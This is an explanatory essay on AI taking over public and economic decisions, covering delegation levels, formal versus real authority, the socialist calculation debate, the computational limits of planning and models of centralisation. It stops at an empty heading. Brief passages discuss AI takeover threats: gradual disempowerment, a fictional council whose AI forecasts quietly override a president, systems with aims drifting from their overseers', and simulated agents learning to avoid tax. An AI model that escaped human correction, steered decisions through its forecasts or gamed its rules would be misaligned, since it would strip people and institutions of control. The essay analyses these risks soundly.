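# Could AI Replace Government and Market Decision-Makers, and Who Would Then Hold Power?

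## What it would mean for AI to take over public and economic decisions

In most countries, four groups decide how a society uses its money, labour and public services. Politicians set overall priorities, as when a parliament passes a budget that gives hospitals more money and roads less. Officials apply general rules to particular people and firms. A caseworker, for example, decides whether a warehouse worker with a back injury qualifies for disability pay. Investors choose which ventures get capital, and a pension fund that declines to buy a company's bonds may leave the company without the money for its next factory. Company boards hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest commitments, such as buying a rival. Voters and customers influence all four groups through elections and purchases.

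Each of these people holds a decision right, the recognised authority to settle a question. Computers have helped them for decades, mostly by keeping records and doing sums. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also read the file, compare the options and act on the result. Delegation means letting such a system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person used to make. If delegation spread to most public and economic decisions, AI would in effect be running both government and business. This could happen one office at a time, without a coup or a new constitution, while the same people still formally approved the decisions.

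### Five degrees of delegation

Suppose a city wants one caterer to supply lunches to its forty schools for three years, and five firms bid. The city could involve an AI system in the choice at any of five levels.

1. The AI informs. It reads the five bids, checks the arithmetic and points out that one firm's hygiene certificate has expired. A procurement officer compares the bids and picks the winner.
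2. The AI recommends. It scores the bids and puts one firm at the top, with reasons. Nothing happens until the officer signs.
3. The AI decides subject to a human veto. It picks the firm and sends out the award, which takes effect after ten days unless the officer stops it.
4. The AI decides alone. It awards the contract, pays the caterer and, if lunches keep arriving late, ends the contract and finds another firm. The city council has laid down the aims, for instance that price counts for 60 per cent of the score and nutrition for 40, but nobody reviews the award.
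5. The AI sets the goals. It chooses the weights itself, and may conclude that the city should spend less on lunches and more on school buses.

Replacing an official's approval of AI recommendations with a power to veto AI decisions reverses the effect of doing nothing. An officer too busy to open the file holds up the contract when the AI only recommends, but if she has only a veto, the contract goes ahead without her review. Letting the AI set the goals is a bigger change still, because data about caterers can't establish how much extra a healthier lunch is worth. That depends on whose interests count and for how much, and deciding this is a large part of what elections are for. A city would probably give the AI more authority over some decisions than others, letting it decide alone on small purchases but only make recommendations on large ones.

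### Formal and real authority

Human oversight is a requirement that a person can review, correct or stop an AI system's decision. It exists on paper wherever an officer signs or holds a veto, but its value depends on how much control the officer has in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often have little real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their directors, top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose, and a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

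Their model explains how this happens without anyone breaking a rule. Think of a transport minister who has the right to choose among several road projects, and a subordinate who looks into them for her. At the start neither knows which project is good. The minister can put effort into finding out; with probability *E* she learns everything relevant, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns everything with probability *e*. If the minister knows, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she does not know and the subordinate does, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because a project picked blindly could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how well it serves her interests. If *g(E)* is the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

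*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*

The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. These cases arise with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and the minister could have overruled the subordinate in all of them.

Suppose the minister is informed about half of the proposals (*E* = 0.5) and her subordinate about nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). His choice then stands in 45 per cent of cases. If an AI system takes over his work and sends her so many more proposals that she can study only one in ten (*E* = 0.1), and *e* stays the same, the system's choice stands in 81 per cent of cases, although the statute still gives her the decision.

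Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of this kind of loss. Company directors who first look at the annual report when it is put before them, for example, usually have to approve it. AI seems likely to increase both overload and urgency, because it produces proposals quickly and cheaply and is often most valuable where a fast answer matters. The loss also depends on whether the minister can check what she receives. She can verify in a minute that a certificate has expired, but if she is given only a score of 87 out of 100, she can only accept or reject it.

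Losing real authority need not hurt the minister. If *α* is close to 1, the subordinate picks roughly what she would have picked, and she saves herself the reading. A human subordinate may prefer projects that are less trouble or that help his career. Software's choices may differ from hers for other reasons. Its supplier may profit more from some choices than from others, and its training may have left it with aims slightly different from hers. The practical difficulty is knowing *α*, because a minister who has stopped reading the files has few ways to find out.

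Aghion and Tirole argue that giving away formal authority has a benefit, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to work hard at finding good projects. Software needs no such encouragement, so this standard reason for letting a subordinate decide alone is probably weaker for AI than for people. AI can also help the minister. A system that only informs her makes it easier to learn about each project, which raises *E* and returns real authority to her. Whether she gains or loses authority overall depends on whether her capacity to check proposals grows faster than the number of proposals.

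*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario in which the checking fails. In the early 2030s, a council of officials and AI executives directs American AI development, using systems from one dominant company. The president proposes to block that company's merger with a rival. The council's economic models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it illustrates how a president could keep every legal power and still lose the decision to whoever controls the forecasts.

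### Power and its four possible holders

Power is the ability to decide outcomes despite opposition. Real authority can fall well short of this, though the difference becomes visible only when somebody objects. The system that awards the lunch contract controls the award, but the council still holds power if it can switch the system off and cancel the contract.

Power is already unevenly distributed, but it could become much more concentrated. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. If AI took over most decisions, power could pass to the owners of the systems, to rulers, to the systems themselves or to the wider public.

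AI could give more power to the people who own it. Where machines do the work, money that used to go to wages goes to the machines' owners. Large projects and companies have also needed many willing people, some 130,000 for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 1.5 million to run Amazon today, and 80,000 Hours argues that an AI workforce would remove the need to persuade them. Rulers could also gain power if systems that follow orders replaced the officials and soldiers whose cooperation they now need. Either outcome would be power concentration, in which a small group can make society's main decisions without effective checks. The two could also merge, as they do in the fictional council.

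AI systems would hold power if no person or institution could still overrule them. This might happen suddenly, if systems seized control, or slowly, through what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Outside academic papers, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*, described a dispute in November 2026 over "Handoverism", which concerned whether anyone who builds very powerful AI can avoid handing power over to it and, if not, whether they should build it at all.

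People tend to forget that the wider public could also hold power. Strong competition among AI suppliers could give nearly everyone access to capable systems, and 80,000 Hours also mentions that AI might make direct democracy easier by adding up the preferences of millions of people. It treats these as real possibilities but worries more about the forces working against them.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

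AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with limited human direction, can now complete some technical jobs that take a skilled person most of a working day, but they often fail at shorter ones. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Before its latest update, METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. That update, published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says that some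 capabilities are still growing exponentially while judgement is improving more slowly. It reports that models designed new tests for AI and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The time scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Records of real work give lower figures than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents at the company completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. Tasks must be far shorter for agents to succeed 80 per cent of the time, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI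 are Wrong* by the commentator Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

### Ability, adoption and gain

Arguments about AI in government and business often fail to separate the questions of whether AI can do these jobs, whether people will hand them over, and who gains if they do. Evidence on one question does little to answer the others.

AI's abilities have been measured on work unlike most public and economic decisions. METR warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean an AI can do a day's work in any job. Its tasks are mostly software tasks with clear success criteria, and they suit a newcomer without an experienced professional's background. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic score. Parts of the lunch contract, such as checking prices and certificates, resemble METR's tasks, but judging whether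 a caterer with a thin record will still be solvent in two years does not, and a budget vote resembles them even less. Success also varies greatly within a single workplace. OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves in 79 per cent of cases when they monitored the training of a model, but in 25 per cent when they wrote the code that runs finished models. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the work of ministers or boards, and planning a whole economy by computer, the most ambitious version of the job, raises difficulties of its own.

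The answer may also change quickly. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, a leading AI company, and estimated that scores on the company's own index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself, with human researchers still in control. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Even if the estimate is right, faster progress on well-specified tests may not bring equal progress in judgement.

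Institutions may adopt an AI system before it can do the whole job, or reject one that can. A city short of staff might let a mediocre system award contracts because it is cheap and never late. Another might reject an excellent system because the law requires a human signature, or because losing bidders would sue. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their best coding agents for three months, at a time when agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. This is limited evidence that people come to depend on these systems well before the systems can work alone. The researchers are enthusiasts at a company that sells the product, so a benefits office might well answer differently.

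Who gains depends on who can change the system. If the city runs it and the council can alter the weights, any savings go to local taxpayers and control stays where it was. If only the supplier can alter it, the supplier gains more power over the city than a bidder for school lunches ever had. A mayor with private access to the settings could steer contracts to friends. Money and power may also go to different people. Schools could get better lunches for less money while the council loses its ability to change the system, and a survey of parents' satisfaction with the lunches would miss that loss.

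## Whether AI could plan an economy

In a centrally planned economy, one authority decides how to allocate goods and investment, instead of leaving this to market prices. An AI system that planned a whole country's economy would make decisions that millions of managers, investors and shoppers now make separately, so this would be the most complete form of AI control over an economy. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether any planner could do this. They had human officials in mind, but most of their objections also apply to software.

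### The socialist calculation debate

The debate began when Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, asked how a state that owned every mine and factory would choose between different ways of making things. People could still trade consumer goods, such as cigars for cigarettes, so these would have something like prices. But nobody would buy or sell coal mines, turbines or steel, and Mises argued that goods that are never traded can have no price. A government might, for example, have to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. The two projects use different amounts of concrete, machinery and skilled labour over many years. A private company can add up these costs in money. The state would have only quantities such as tonnes and hours, with no common unit, so it could choose the more wasteful project without knowing it.

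Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied to Mises in 1936 that the state could find prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in his introduction to Mises's essay. A planning board announces a price for every input, and the managers of state enterprises produce as cheaply as they can at those prices. If they ask for more steel than there is, the board raises the price, and if steel piles up, the board lowers it.

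Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist like Mises, thought that both the question and the answer left out the hardest part, which was getting the data. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if somebody had all the data. He argued that nobody ever does, because much of what matters is local knowledge, meaning facts about particular places, people and moments that people on the spot know and a distant authority does not. Prices let people act on each other's local knowledge without sharing it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and a manufacturer a thousand miles away uses less of it without needing to know why.

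In *The Computer and the Market*, Lange (1967) wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, slow and prone to swings, which makes some people richer and others poorer while prices adjust. He also thought computers could guide long-term investment, which markets do badly because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a large investment changes those conditions. But he conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that a computer's forecasts of what consumers want would still have to be checked against real sales.

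Historians disagree about who won the socialist calculation debate. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) describes two accounts. Most economists after the Second World War accepted the first, which holds that Lange had shown planning could work in principle. The later account holds that the two sides were addressing different questions. Lange was explaining how to reach equilibrium in an unchanging economy, while Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy adjusts when techniques and tastes keep changing. If the later account is right, a faster computer won't remove the difficulty, which is that nobody can write down the equations.

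An AI planner would have to compute a plan, collect the data for it, get truthful reports from people with reasons to lie, and choose the plan's goals. Lange's computer deals with the first task.

### Computing a plan

Suppose an economy makes only coats and blankets, and has 240 kilograms of wool and 320 hours of labour. A coat takes 2 kilograms and 4 hours. A blanket takes 3 kilograms and 2 hours. The planner values a coat at 5 points and a blanket at 4. If *x* is the number of coats and *y* the number of blankets, the planner has to

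maximise 5*x* + 4*y*

subject to 2*x* + 3*y* ≤ 240 (wool)

and 4*x* + 2*y* ≤ 320 (labour),

with neither *x* nor *y* below zero. This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered the method, hoped to use it on the whole national economy, as *Programming the USSR* recounts.

The best plan lies at a corner of the range that the limits allow. If the economy makes only coats, labour runs out at 80 coats, worth 400 points. If it makes only blankets, wool runs out at 80 blankets, worth 320. At the remaining corner, labour and wool run out together. Doubling the wool equation gives 4*x* + 6*y* = 480, and subtracting the labour equation leaves 4*y* = 160. The best plan is therefore 60 coats and 40 blankets, worth 460 points.

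The solution also supplies prices that no market has set. One more kilogram of wool would raise the value of the best plan by 0.75 points, to 460.75, so wool has a "shadow price" of 0.75. By the same method, an hour of labour is worth 0.875. A scarf that takes one kilogram and one hour therefore uses inputs worth 1.625 points, and the planner should approve it only if a scarf is worth more than that. Shadow prices give the planner the common unit that Mises thought a state could not have. The planner can calculate them without any trade in wool, but only after learning every other number in the problem.

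With two products the sum takes a minute by hand. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out what happens with millions. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, took the best guarantee for the standard methods, under which the number of steps grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *n* is the number of quantities to decide, *m* the number of limits and *ε* the error the planner will tolerate. If *m* grows along with *n*, the work grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5. Twice as many products then mean about eleven times as much work, and a thousand times as many mean some 30 billion times as much.

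The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good desktop program of 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the two as different goods. With a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion variables and would take about a thousand years to compute, even on Shalizi's assumption. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. No known method makes it easier to compute the prices alone and leave the rest to firms.

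Cottrell and Cockshott had reached a far more optimistic estimate two decades earlier. They calculated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would need to work out the inputs for a given list of outputs in an economy with 10 million products. The textbook method would take 1.5 million years, and successive approximation would take about three years. The time fell to 17 minutes when they accounted for most products needing perhaps a hundred direct inputs, not millions. By the same arithmetic, an ordinary laptop could now finish in well under a minute.

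The two estimates answer different questions. In the coat-and-blanket economy, Cottrell and Cockshott start from an order for 60 coats and 40 blankets and calculate that it needs 240 kilograms of wool and 320 hours. This is harder in a real economy, because making steel takes coal and mining coal takes steel. Shalizi's calculation determines how many coats and blankets to make, which here is 60 and 40. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) objected that the method in an earlier paper by Cockshott takes the list of outputs as given and assumes only one way to make each product. Cottrell and Cockshott have a partial answer. They would measure costs in hours of labour and adjust production to what people take from the shops, which would supply the list of outputs. That brings back some of Lange's trial and error, and with it a market for consumer goods.

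Computers have become much faster since either estimate. A current one-exaflop supercomputer, which performs a billion billion operations a second, is about 200 million times as fast as a single desktop processor. On raw speed alone, it would cut Shalizi's thousand years to a few minutes. But it reaches this speed by running tens of thousands of processors at once, and Shalizi argues that economic problems are hard to divide into separate parts because every industry competes for the same labour. The plan's level of detail matters even more. If the plan had to distinguish a million combinations of place and date instead of a thousand, the same machine would need roughly 160,000 years, even if the work could be divided perfectly among its processors.

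Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, get a similarly forbidding number for a different task. They estimate that a one-exaflop machine would take 108,529 years to share out 373 million goods, the number Amazon lists, among 8.2 billion people and firms, though it could share out a total of about 59,000 goods in a day. The paper appeared in a journal of the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek. It assumes that the value of each good to a person may depend on how much that person has of every other good, which is reasonable for goods used together, such as bats and balls, but hardly for unrelated ones such as toothpaste and ball-bearings. If each good interacted with only a hundred others, the same calculation would give about eleven days. Markets don't solve the full problem perfectly either, so requiring a planner to solve it is a severe test.

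Better methods could help as much as faster machines. Martin Grötschel, a specialist in optimisation, found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, and he credited most of the gain to better algorithms. AI may find more. But real production will still involve fixed costs, which take a problem outside the class that the fast methods can handle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs nearly as much empty as full. Airlines cope by accepting good schedules instead of perfect ones. A national planner could do the same, so computation looks like a serious obstacle to a perfect plan but a much smaller one to a tolerable plan.

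### Collecting the data

Soviet planners never had the data for a detailed plan. Cottrell and Cockshott note that the first Soviet table of inputs and outputs, built in 1960, distinguished only 157 products. Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, cites a researcher of the period who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent modelling.

AI could do much of this drudgery. Language models can read invoices, match two suppliers' descriptions of the same bolt and query a figure that looks wrong. Cottrell and Cockshott proposed in the 1990s to link cheap computers in every enterprise through a national network with universal product codes, and many large companies now track their stock in roughly this way. AI also weakens Hayek's argument that a central authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location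 or quality. A modern system can keep a separate record for each bale of wool, including a storeman's note that it is damp.

An AI planner can't collect information that nobody has yet. Suppose wool becomes expensive and a tailor, trying to save money, discovers that a cotton lining keeps people just as warm. No survey could have found this out before the price rose, because the tailor had no reason to try it. Writing in 2023 about big data and quantum computing, Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel argue that more powerful machines don't solve Hayek's problem, because some knowledge arises only when people act. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a related point the same year in a column for Project Syndicate. He reads Hayek as concerned above all with how people adapt to change, and therefore with how they create information as well as use it. He suggests that even an all-powerful language model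 could not deal with knowledge that by its nature never enters statistics.

An essay discussed by readers at the Cosmos Institute argues that a planner has no fixed economy to measure, because people change their expectations and behaviour once they know that someone is planning. For example, if a planner announces that coats will be scarce next winter, people buy coats now.

An AI planner could respond by running its own experiments, such as testing cotton linings in ten workshops, much as online shops test different prices on different customers. But it would first have to think of trying cotton linings, and thousands of tailors with their own money at stake will probably come up with more ideas than one system, at least until that system is far more inventive than they are. The planner could leave the tailors free to experiment and give them a reason to, but it would then be letting them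 make some of the decisions.

### Getting truthful reports

A planner also depends on people who know more than it does and may gain by hiding what they know. Suppose the coat factory says that a coat takes 5 hours to make when it takes 4. The planner puts the false figure into the linear programme and orders about 44 coats and 51 blankets, which reduces the plan's value from 460 points to 422. The workers have 44 spare hours, but the planner's records show every hour in use.

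Soviet managers had good reason to hide spare capacity, since admitting to it could bring a higher target the next year. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with such lies. They don't cancel out across thousands of factories, as random errors tend to, because they are all in the same direction. Economists have designed payment schemes that make honesty worthwhile, although the planner usually has to let the person with the information keep some of the gain.

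AI should make crude lies harder to sustain. A system that sees the factory's electricity use, its deliveries of wool and the times at which finished coats leave the building could work out that they take about 4 hours each. It would have more trouble with a new product, which has no record to compare, or with claims about what a factory could do if it tried. Managers would have AI as well, and could use it to produce records that agree with one another. In a competitive market nobody has to catch the lie, because a firm that hides its spare hours loses sales to one that uses them. (Managers inside large private companies hide things from head office all the same.)

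### Choosing the goal

The coat-and-blanket plan depends on the planner's decision to value a coat at 5 points and a blanket at 4. If a blanket is worth 8 points instead, the best plan is 80 blankets and no coats. A faster computer would find this plan sooner, but it could not determine whether 8 is the right value.

Kantorovich avoided having to weigh one good against another by fixing the proportions in advance, say three blankets for every two coats, and making as many sets as possible. But somebody still has to choose the proportions. Shalizi argues that citizens could vote only on summaries of a plan, because no one can read one with billions of entries. Officials or software would fill in the details, and each detail would favour some people over others. A dictator would have the same problem, since one person cannot have real preferences about every product, down to each size of shoe.

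AI could help people express what they want by questioning millions of them about their lives and estimating how much weight each would give to different goals. Those weights would still conflict, and no method of combining them satisfies everyone. People also misjudge what they want until they have it, so the planner would need continual feedback like that which a shop gets from its sales.

Markets also weight people's wants, though nobody states the weights. Shalizi points out that buyers count only as far as they can pay, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger. Market prices also tend to leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. Mises himself admitted that a money calculation for a waterworks leaves out the beauty of the waterfall it spoils. A planner can include such things directly. If the coat factory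 pollutes a river, the planner can add a pollution limit to the linear programme, and the solution shows how many fewer coats can be made as a result. Governments can use this method to set pollution charges without planning anything else.

The more serious danger is that a planner has accurate information about people's needs and disregards them. Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information about the region and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better data would have made the seizures more thorough. Similarly, the monitoring that would let an AI planner catch a dishonest factory manager would also help a hostile ruler find a family's hidden food. The mathematics is the same for both uses, so the safeguard has to come from whoever can remove the planner or change its aims.

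### Experiments with rules designed by AI

Researchers have let AI design the rules of small artificial economies. *The AI Economist*, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues published in 2022, describes a simulated world in which software agents of differing skill gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. An AI planner sets income-tax rates for seven brackets at the start of each tax period and shares out the revenue equally. The agents learn by trial and error to make themselves better off, while the planner learns to raise equality multiplied by productivity. In the team's first report, from 2020, the planner scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than the best alternative, a formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez.

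The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating periods of high and low income, but the planner still did well. This is mildly encouraging about whether a planner could cope with strategic behaviour, though this one could see everyone's true income, which no tax office can. The simulated economy also had only a handful of agents, and the researchers chose the planner's goal.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, also from 2022, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to base an AI system's goal on people's votes. Four players received unequal sums and decided how much to pay into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A rule then divided the fund among them. After playing under two rules, the players voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained the AI system on simulated players that imitated real ones, and rewarded it for winning votes. Its rule won more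 votes than several designed by people, including an equal split and one that paid players in proportion to their contributions. The AI's rule based payouts on the share of their own money that players contributed, which helped poorer players, and gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half.

This is the best evidence that AI can ease the problem of choosing a goal, at least when the choice is small enough for everyone to experience the results before voting. People can't try out a national plan in this way. An option that wins a majority can also treat a minority badly, a risk the researchers acknowledged. They said they were not proposing government by AI.

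In the more recent *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues used a language model as the planner. It proposed tax schedules for up to a hundred simulated workers, each also played by a language model, with a profile based on US census data. The planner's schedules produced more total welfare than Saez's formula did. But because language models made the workers' choices, the result may be weak evidence of how real people would respond to the same taxes. None of the three experiments required the planner to find out what an economy could produce.

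### Planning parts of an economy

A country can plan parts of its economy without having a single national plan. Shalizi cites the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars viewing the Earth through a telescope that shows organisations as green areas and market trades as red lines. Most of the picture would be green, even in capitalist countries, because most people work inside organisations, where managers direct them. Planning works there because the problem is limited and the goal is fairly clear. A retailer can plan the stock of a thousand shops without deciding what a society should value. As computing power grows, one office can plan more, and how much it should leave to local managers becomes a practical question.

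One reader at the Cosmos Institute argues against the sceptics that, although complete central planning may be impossible, states with AI could still plan far more than they do now, and do a good deal of damage in the process. The same discussion includes a caution that language models are not optimisation programs, so a model that writes a persuasive plan may not have solved anything. The two kinds of software work better together, with the language model gathering the data and the optimisation program doing the calculations.

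Centralisation could also come from the suppliers of AI. Acemoglu worried in 2023 that Alphabet and Microsoft were in the business of centralising information and that much of humanity might come to rely on the same model. The leading companies now also include OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but they are still few. If thousands of separate firms asked the same few models what to make and what to charge, their decisions could become much more alike, and a supplier that adjusted its model could shift prices and investment across a whole economy. Acemoglu would use regulation to keep decisions decentralised, although Hayek's defence of decentralisation is usually read as an argument against regulation.

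## When decisions move from local managers to the centre

AI could move decisions towards the centre of an economy even without a national plan. A chain of cafés, for example, can let each local manager choose the menu and staff, or make these choices for every café at headquarters. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will make control from headquarters more efficient. They expect firms to grow larger, a few firms to take more of each industry's sales, and local managers to have less say.

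### Two cafés and a headquarters

Their model has two local managers, a headquarters and the assets they work with, which in this example are two cafés. Whoever owns a café controls everything the contracts leave open. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then makes investments that no contract can specify. Headquarters might build a better way of forecasting demand, and a manager might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. A contract can't usefully require her to learn this, because no court could check whether she did. Finally, the business earns a surplus and the parties bargain over it.

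Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the bargain gives each party its Shapley value, a measure of contribution from game theory. This is the average amount a party adds to earnings when it joins the business, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. In this model the two managers can't do business together without headquarters.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each manager owns her café. Alone, she would earn $20,000 a year. One manager and headquarters would earn $100,000, and all three parties would earn $260,000, because headquarters can coordinate the two cafés' supplies and advertising. The three parties can join in six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds $20,000. In one, she joins second, after headquarters, and adds $100,000. In the other two, she joins last and adds $160,000. Her share is the average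 of these six amounts, $80,000. The other manager gets the same, and headquarters gets the remaining $100,000.

The $20,000 she could earn alone counts in half of the orders. If headquarters owned her café, this figure would be zero and her share would be smaller, so ownership affects how much she gains from working harder. She bears the whole burden of her effort but receives only part of what it earns, so she does less than would be best for the three parties together. Headquarters has the same problem, and the best owner is the one whose ownership does most to correct it.

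### When central ownership yields more

When a manager works with headquarters and only her own café, a little more effort from her adds *v* to earnings. If headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them, the same effort adds *λv*, where *λ* is at least 1 and measures the gain from coordination. If she runs her café without headquarters, the same effort adds *αv*, where *α* is between 0 and 1 and measures how well she can do without it.

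Working with headquarters but without the other manager has a weight of one sixth in her Shapley value, and working by herself has a weight of one half. The remaining third of the weight belongs to the case in which all three work together. Her effort is worth the same in that case whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. What is left of her incentive is

*λv*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and

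*v*/6 + *αv*/2 if she owns her own.

Multiplying both by 6/*v* shows that she has more reason to work hard under central ownership when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make the total surplus larger under central ownership. With *α* at 0.2, the condition requires coordination to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she can do nothing without headquarters, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can also produce the larger surplus when the condition fails, if headquarters' investments matter much more than the managers'. AI could create this situation. If software learns what each neighbourhood likes to eat, the managers' own efforts to find out add little, and the surplus depends almost entirely on headquarters' incentives.

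In the model so far, headquarters can run any café it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek's argument about local knowledge by giving each manager a second asset, her knowledge, and assuming that her café is worth nothing without it. If she can't pass this knowledge on, owning the café gives headquarters no extra incentive to invest, because it can't use the café without her. But when headquarters owns the café, she loses the option of running it by herself, so she invests less. The total is then always larger when the managers own the cafés, however valuable coordination is.

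### How AI changes the comparison

AI makes some of this knowledge transferable. Software can turn paper records into data, learn an expert's habits from recordings of her work, and find patterns that local staff had not noticed. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that detailed sales data can now give Walmart's headquarters the advantage. Once the knowledge can be transferred along with the café, headquarters can use both, and the condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α* applies again.

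AI also increases the amount of knowledge that headquarters can use. A report on every café is no help if nobody at headquarters has time to read it. Suppose there are *N* managers with one asset each, and headquarters can process only *K* of the assets, so that coordination benefits only those. If the managers are alike, central ownership yields more when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

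With two managers and *K* = 2, this is the earlier condition. For a chain of 100 cafés with *α* at 0.2, the required gain from coordination falls steeply as *K* rises:

| Cafés that headquarters can process (*K*) | Central ownership yields more if *λ* is above |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

At *K* = 20, coordination would have to make a manager's effort six times as valuable, which few businesses could expect. At *K* = 100, an improvement of just over 20 per cent is enough. If *λ* were 1.5, central ownership would pass the test once headquarters could process information from 81 cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* because language models can read hundreds of pages at once, look up records in very large databases, and do both ever faster.

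The formula compares a headquarters that owns all the cafés with one that owns none, which makes partial centralisation look harder than it is. A headquarters that can process 20 cafés could buy just those 20 and leave the other 80 to their managers. By the same reasoning, this would be worthwhile if *λ* were above about 1.2, rather than 6. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's slides for a September 2025 talk, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, contain a more gradual version, in which more local knowledge moves to the centre as *K* rises.

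Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't expect every decision to move to the centre. AI systems handle common situations better than rare ones, and a manager may notice from a regular customer's face that something is wrong. Some decisions have to be made faster than a message can travel to headquarters and back. Laws may require a human professional, and people may prefer a human judge or coach. Local control may also be better in turbulent periods, when conditions change before the centre can react. The two economists expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they assume AI that can do all the thinking people can, which nobody has yet.

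### Who receives the surplus

The model compares total surplus under different owners, but a larger total does not mean that everyone gets more. Suppose headquarters buys both cafés, and AI has learned most of what the managers know. Better incentives raise the total from $260,000 to $300,000. Headquarters could earn $180,000 with no managers and $240,000 with one, while a manager without a café can earn nothing by herself. Each manager therefore adds nothing in the three orders in which she joins before headquarters, and $60,000 in the other three. Her Shapley value falls from $80,000 to $30,000, while that of headquarters rises from $100,000 to $240,000.

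If the managers owned the cafés, each could refuse to sell for less than the $50,000 a year they would lose. Headquarters gains $140,000, so it could pay them both and still be $40,000 better off. These figures leave out what each party spends on its investments. The model assumes that the parties reach an agreement like this at the start. In real firms, many managers are employees who never owned the café and have nothing to sell. Headquarters may have trained its software on records of their work without paying them for it.

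Customers and the public have no part in the bargain. Some of the extra surplus could come from higher prices if a chain owns every café in town and has no competitors left. That would be an externality, which the condition for central ownership doesn't include. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic power can bring political power, but their formula doesn't include that either.

### Evidence from before advanced AI

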